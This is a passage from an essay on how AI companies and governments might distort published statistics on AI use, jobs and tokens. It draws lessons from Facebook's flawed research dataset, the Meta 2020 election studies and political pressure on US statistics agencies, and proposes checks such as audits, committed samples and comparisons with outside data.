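Companies also do all of these things for honest reasons. They exclude products whose logs they have promised not to read, and replace classifiers when better ones come out. A choice is easier to trust if the company made it before seeing the results and explained it. Outsiders can rarely prove intent, but they can record which way each change moved the figures. If a company changes its method ten times, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower its growth rate, the chance that all ten raise it is 1 in 1,024. Such a run would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove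 that the company meant to mislead, since a company that keeps adding products to its count will raise the total every time.

### What companies gain and lose

Companies want figures on users and revenue to be high because growth attracts investors and customers, while figures on lost jobs or harmful requests invite regulation and lawsuits. Studies of how much time a product saves also help the company. Constellation Research's *OpenAI takes stab at gauging productivity gains, AI economic impact* observes that technology vendors have long published such research and that it always includes some marketing.

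A high user count can appeal to investors but also bring extra legal duties in the EU, where the threshold is 45 million average monthly users. Suppose a chatbot grows by 5 million users a month, from 30 million to 55 million over six months. Its average is 42.5 million, so the company can truthfully give regulators a number below the threshold and give investors its latest count of 55 million. An agency should compare what a company tells each audience.

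An AI company that sells to employers also has reasons to slant job figures in opposite directions. It has reason to stress to employers how much work its product can take over, and to lawmakers how much the product helps the people who already do the work.

Token totals are especially easy to inflate if anyone starts to reward them, as could happen with the national total that China's government already publicizes. The agent in the earlier example processed 20.1 million tokens in 200 steps of 1,000 new tokens each. If its maker splits the same work into 400 steps of 500 tokens, the agent reads and writes the same 200,000 tokens of new text but processes 40.1 million. A company with a token target could nearly double its count this way without doing more for its customers.

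### The Facebook link dataset

Researchers who relied on Facebook's data learned how hard it is for outsiders to spot an error. In 2018 the company began working with academics through the consortium Social Science One to study misinformation. The safeguards looked strong. According to Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ*, nonprofit foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook could reject only proposals or publications that broke the law or endangered users' privacy. If Facebook withheld relevant data, the academics running the project had a duty to tell the public.

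The main dataset covered web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times since January 2017. For each link, it gave the number of views, clicks and shares, broken down by user traits such as age, country and political leaning. Facebook added random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.

Facebook gave misinformation researchers data that left out roughly half of its US users, and the researchers did not know this for about two years. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the dataset included only people who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) recounts that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed the problem when the data did not match a report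 on widely viewed content that Facebook had published in August 2021.

Facebook admitted the error on September 10, on a monthly call with about three dozen researchers. Data from other countries were unaffected, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The company blamed a technical error, apologized, and said a corrected version would take weeks. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that researchers had lost months of work and that some doctoral degrees were at risk. One researcher worried that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose.

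The evidence suggests the error was accidental. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis on the corrected data in their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Fake news made up 7 percent of clicks in December 2018, down from 10 percent in the faulty version. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so the company had no obvious motive for it.

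Facebook's disclosed rule of including only links with at least 100 public shares distorted the data more than the hidden error did. In a panel run by the audience measurement company Nielsen, fake news made up 2.5 percent of clicks from Facebook. Applying the 100-share rule raised the figure to 7 percent, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links. The error, which left out some users, added another three points. Even without it, the dataset would have been badly misleading as a picture of all of Facebook.

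Allen, Mobius and colleagues also had a sign of the error before anyone recognized it. In their first paper, published in July 2021, they limited Nielsen's panel to the links in Facebook's dataset and found 7 percent fake news, compared with 10 percent in Facebook's own data. The gap could have had a harmless cause, such as a different mix of phones and computers, but it disappeared once Facebook restored the missing users.

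### The 2020 election studies

In a second project, 17 academics worked directly with researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 US election. In one experiment, they gave some users a news feed in reverse chronological order, and in another they studied the effect of removing reshared posts. The rules again favored independence. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what the papers said. The academics took no money from Meta, though the company paid for the studies.

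Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed more than 500 hours of the project's meetings. In an interview for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but thought that nobody should use the project as a model because the academics had only "independence by permission."

The academics never held the raw data on individual users and had to work through Meta's staff. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who follows whom and did not get it. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team was using. Wagner could not tell whether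 this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects. So many of the first headlines in July 2023 suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political division. Wagner also offers an innocent explanation, that experiments are the quickest studies to analyze. An agency could easily face the same choice if an AI company offered to deliver its least awkward tables first.

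Meta described the results more favorably than the academics did. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to research showing little evidence that its platforms' key features "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that nobody serious claims social media is the only cause. He and the journal *Science* thought Clegg's statement went beyond the findings. Clegg also stressed that the academics did not answer to Meta and that the company could not restrict what they found. That is compatible with Wagner's criticism, which was about access to data and the order of work.

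#### The feed that changed during the experiment

One of the papers reported that Facebook's usual algorithm showed people 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. In 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues disputed the paper in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointing out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to the algorithm around the election to reduce the visibility of unreliable news. Using a separate Facebook dataset, they found that the fraction of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent during this period.

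If the emergency changes had caused that whole drop and had applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.591 divided by 0.76 is 0.78). The real correction is probably smaller, because the drop began only in November. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently.

The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, that their paper had acknowledged this limit, and that their conclusions stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner confirmed that Facebook had announced them publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them much. The editor of *Science*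 decided the paper needed no correction, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Meta had a good public reason for the changes, and there is no evidence that it made them to influence the study. But an AI company could make similar changes to alter the behavior that an agency measures. If it made its chatbot ask a clarifying question before every task, users would reply more often, and more conversations would count as collaboration. The agency's definitions and classifier would be the same, and the published figures would be correct.

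### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The closest case in AI is about which studies a company publishes. In late 2025 *Wired* reported that four people close to the matter thought OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the negative effects of AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left that September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of his team had left. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica (2025).

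Cunningham's complaint deserves weight because he coauthored OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham*. But the public knows his message only through unnamed sources, and nobody has alleged that OpenAI altered a published figure.

Selective publication can mislead without any false figures. Suppose AI has no average effect on hiring, and a company's economists run ten studies. By chance, five find a small gain and five find a small loss. If the company publishes only the first five, readers will see five sound studies that all show a gain. A regular series like OpenAI Signals is less vulnerable, because outsiders would notice a missing quarter but not an abandoned study. Companies could reduce the problem by registering each study publicly before it starts.

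### Political pressure on statistics agencies

Governments have similar motives, and more power over the people who produce the numbers. On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), hours after a weak jobs report that also lowered the estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Such revisions are routine because some employers answer the survey late, and the commissioner does not calculate the figures.

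Nobody has shown that the dismissal changed a published number, but officials who expect to lose their jobs over a revision may delay it, or avoid starting series that need frequent revision. New AI statistics will need many revisions, and BLS would run the Workforce Transparency Act's database. A month after the dismissal, 40 economists asked the labor secretary to collect better data on AI's effects on work, according to HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI's impact*. One of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, said that private datasets are not fully representative and that he sees them as a complement to government data.

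An administration can also have survey questions removed. In early 2025, after an executive order on gender identity, the Census Bureau moved to drop questions on the subject from at least four surveys, its former director Robert Santos told NPR (*Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights*, 2025). The questions on AI have stayed, but their wording has changed.

#### What the "Super Intelligence" order changed

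On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" on websites and in reports and other documents. Agencies need not change anything they have already issued, and the order sets no deadline for the switch (Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026)). The order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, so it covers the same technology. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some departments were still using both terms in December.

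The Census Bureau reworded its business survey only 20 days after the signing. The versions that Willison quotes differ in more than the name.

| Part of the question | Wording announced in December 2025 | Wording since October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Artificial Intelligence (AI) | Super Intelligence or SI, with a note that the former name was AI |
| Examples | Technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition | Business uses, such as data analysis, marketing, coding and customer service |
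| Activities covered | Any business function | Any business function |
| Period | The last two weeks | The last two weeks |

The two changes could have opposite effects. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses human abilities, so a firm that uses an ordinary chatbot might answer no. The new examples might remind another firm of a marketing tool it uses and lead it to answer yes. The measured rate has stayed near 25 percent, which could mean that neither change mattered or that they roughly canceled out.

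International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of firms gave that answer, up from between 10 and 11 percent in late 2025, and notes that nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. These answers can hide growth in AI use. If the headline rate, the share of all firms answering yes, stays at 25 percent while the "do not know" share rises from 10.5 to 13.9 percent, the yes share among firms that gave a definite answer rises from 27.9 to 29.0 percent.

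The Bureau would normally test a question before using it, but twenty days left little time for that. For its longer set of AI questions in 2025, the White House budget office required it to complete cognitive testing, in which people explain how they understand each question, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*.

The Bureau could have measured the effect directly with a split sample, sending the old wording to a random half of one panel and the new wording to the other half. With about 10,000 replies to each version, it could have detected a difference of roughly 1.2 percentage points or more. Under the order, though, the Bureau would have had trouble justifying a form that still said "AI."

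The definition may change next. The order asked the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence by November 28. If Congress adopted one limited to the most capable systems, measured use could fall sharply even if businesses' actual use stayed the same. The Bureau should then keep asking about the old, broader category under whatever name the law allows.

### Checks and what each would catch

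No single check covers every kind of distortion, so an agency would need several.

| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agency writes the definitions | Flattering measures and category lines | Records that the company leaves out |
| The company announces changes to its methods and products in advance | Jumps caused by a new classifier or a redesigned app | Changes that the company doesn't mention |
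| The agency fixes the publication dates | Results held back for a better moment | Errors in the results |
| The agency draws the sample and supplies the classifier | Handpicked messages and convenient labels | Accounts missing from the list it samples from |
| An outside auditor inspects the logs and code | Missing accounts, and code that differs from its description | Products redesigned to change how people behave |
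| The law penalizes false reports | Deliberate misreporting that someone has found | Anything that nobody has found |
| The agency compares the results with outside sources | Large omissions and false growth | Small errors |

#### Samples and test accounts

An agency can make its sample of a company's records harder to manipulate by having the company fix the list of messages before the agency chooses the sample. At the end of the month, the company would give every eligible message a code and send the agency a digital fingerprint of the whole list, a short string that changes if anyone edits the list. After receiving the fingerprint, the agency would announce the random number that determines which codes enter the sample. The company would not know which messages to remove before sending the fingerprint, and removing any afterward would change it.

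This would not have exposed Facebook's error, because the missing users would never have been on the list. An agency could look for missing accounts by opening some of its own, without telling the company which ones, and checking whether they appear. If a company omitted half its accounts at random, the chance that 20 test accounts would all be on the list is about one in a million. But Facebook's omission was not random, and 20 test accounts that all followed political pages would have been in the data. The agency's accounts would therefore have to vary as much as real users do.

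#### Audits and penalties

An auditor should trace records in both directions, from the servers' logs to the table to confirm that a message reached the right cell, and from a number in the table back to the messages behind it. The auditor could also have people label a random sample of messages by hand, under strict rules about who may read them. About 2,400 messages are enough to estimate a share to within two percentage points.

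The Facebook project provided for full audits of what each researcher did with the data. An equally thorough audit of how Facebook prepared the data could have found the missing users before anyone published a study. Cody Buntain, one of the researchers affected, said afterward the group should have demanded more effort to show that the data were valid.

Audits work better if a company's staff can speak freely. Wagner recommends legal protection for platform researchers who share data or explain how their company works. An agency could also ask each company to certify every year that it knows of no other records that would materially change the published figures, which would make it harder for staff to answer only the exact question they are asked.

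A penalty deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the offense. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, the strongest remedy for willful misrepresentation would be an injunction, and the EU's fine for a first offense is at most €25,000. If a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected cost of that fine is at most €2,500. But if fines are very large, a company that finds an honest mistake in last year's figures may not report it. A law could waive the penalty for companies that report and correct their own errors within, say, 60 days.

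#### Comparison with outside sources

Sources that the company does not control are the best protection against errors that nobody thought to look for. Each covers a different part of AI use:

- Card spending, such as the payments behind the Ramp index, can confirm growth in paid subscriptions but misses free use.
- Household and business surveys can confirm the number of users, though people forget or misunderstand what they use.
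- Web traffic estimates cover free visitors but miss most use through phone apps and other companies' software.
- Donated chats, which volunteers download from their own accounts and give to researchers, can show whether the company labels conversations correctly.

People who donate their chats are unusual, so the share of coding in their conversations is a poor guide to the share in everyone else's. An agency could instead label the donated chats by hand and use them to test the companies' classifiers, if the donors are varied enough for their chats to cover every major kind of conversation.

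A change in the gap between two sources is more informative than the gap itself, which does not prove that either source is wrong, as Brown argues in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (2026). Suppose a company reports 40 percent more users in a year, while a survey shows 10 percent more and card payments to the company rise by 12 percent. The cause could be real growth in free use by teenagers, if the survey covers only adults, or a decision by the company to count visitors who never log in. The agency should ask the company which it was before publishing the figure.

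The comparison is more precise if the agency first applies the company's rules to the outside source, as the researchers did when they limited Nielsen's panel to the links in Facebook's dataset.

Surveys, unlike conversation logs, can also test claims about jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares two rounds of Census answers about how AI had affected each firm's total employment. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent of firms reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. Two years later, with far more firms using AI, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent. Similarly, nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The agreement is reassuring because the two samples are so different. But both surveys rely on firms' own reports, and a firm that has replaced staff with AI may not want to say so, so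 payroll records would be a stronger test.

Outside sources can check a government's figures in the same way. Private payroll data could help show whether political pressure had distorted an official jobs figure, much as card data cast doubt on an official retail figure in early 2019. This works only if the two sources stay separate, which is another reason for an agency to keep a small survey of its own and for companies to keep publishing their own tables even when they disagree with the agency's.
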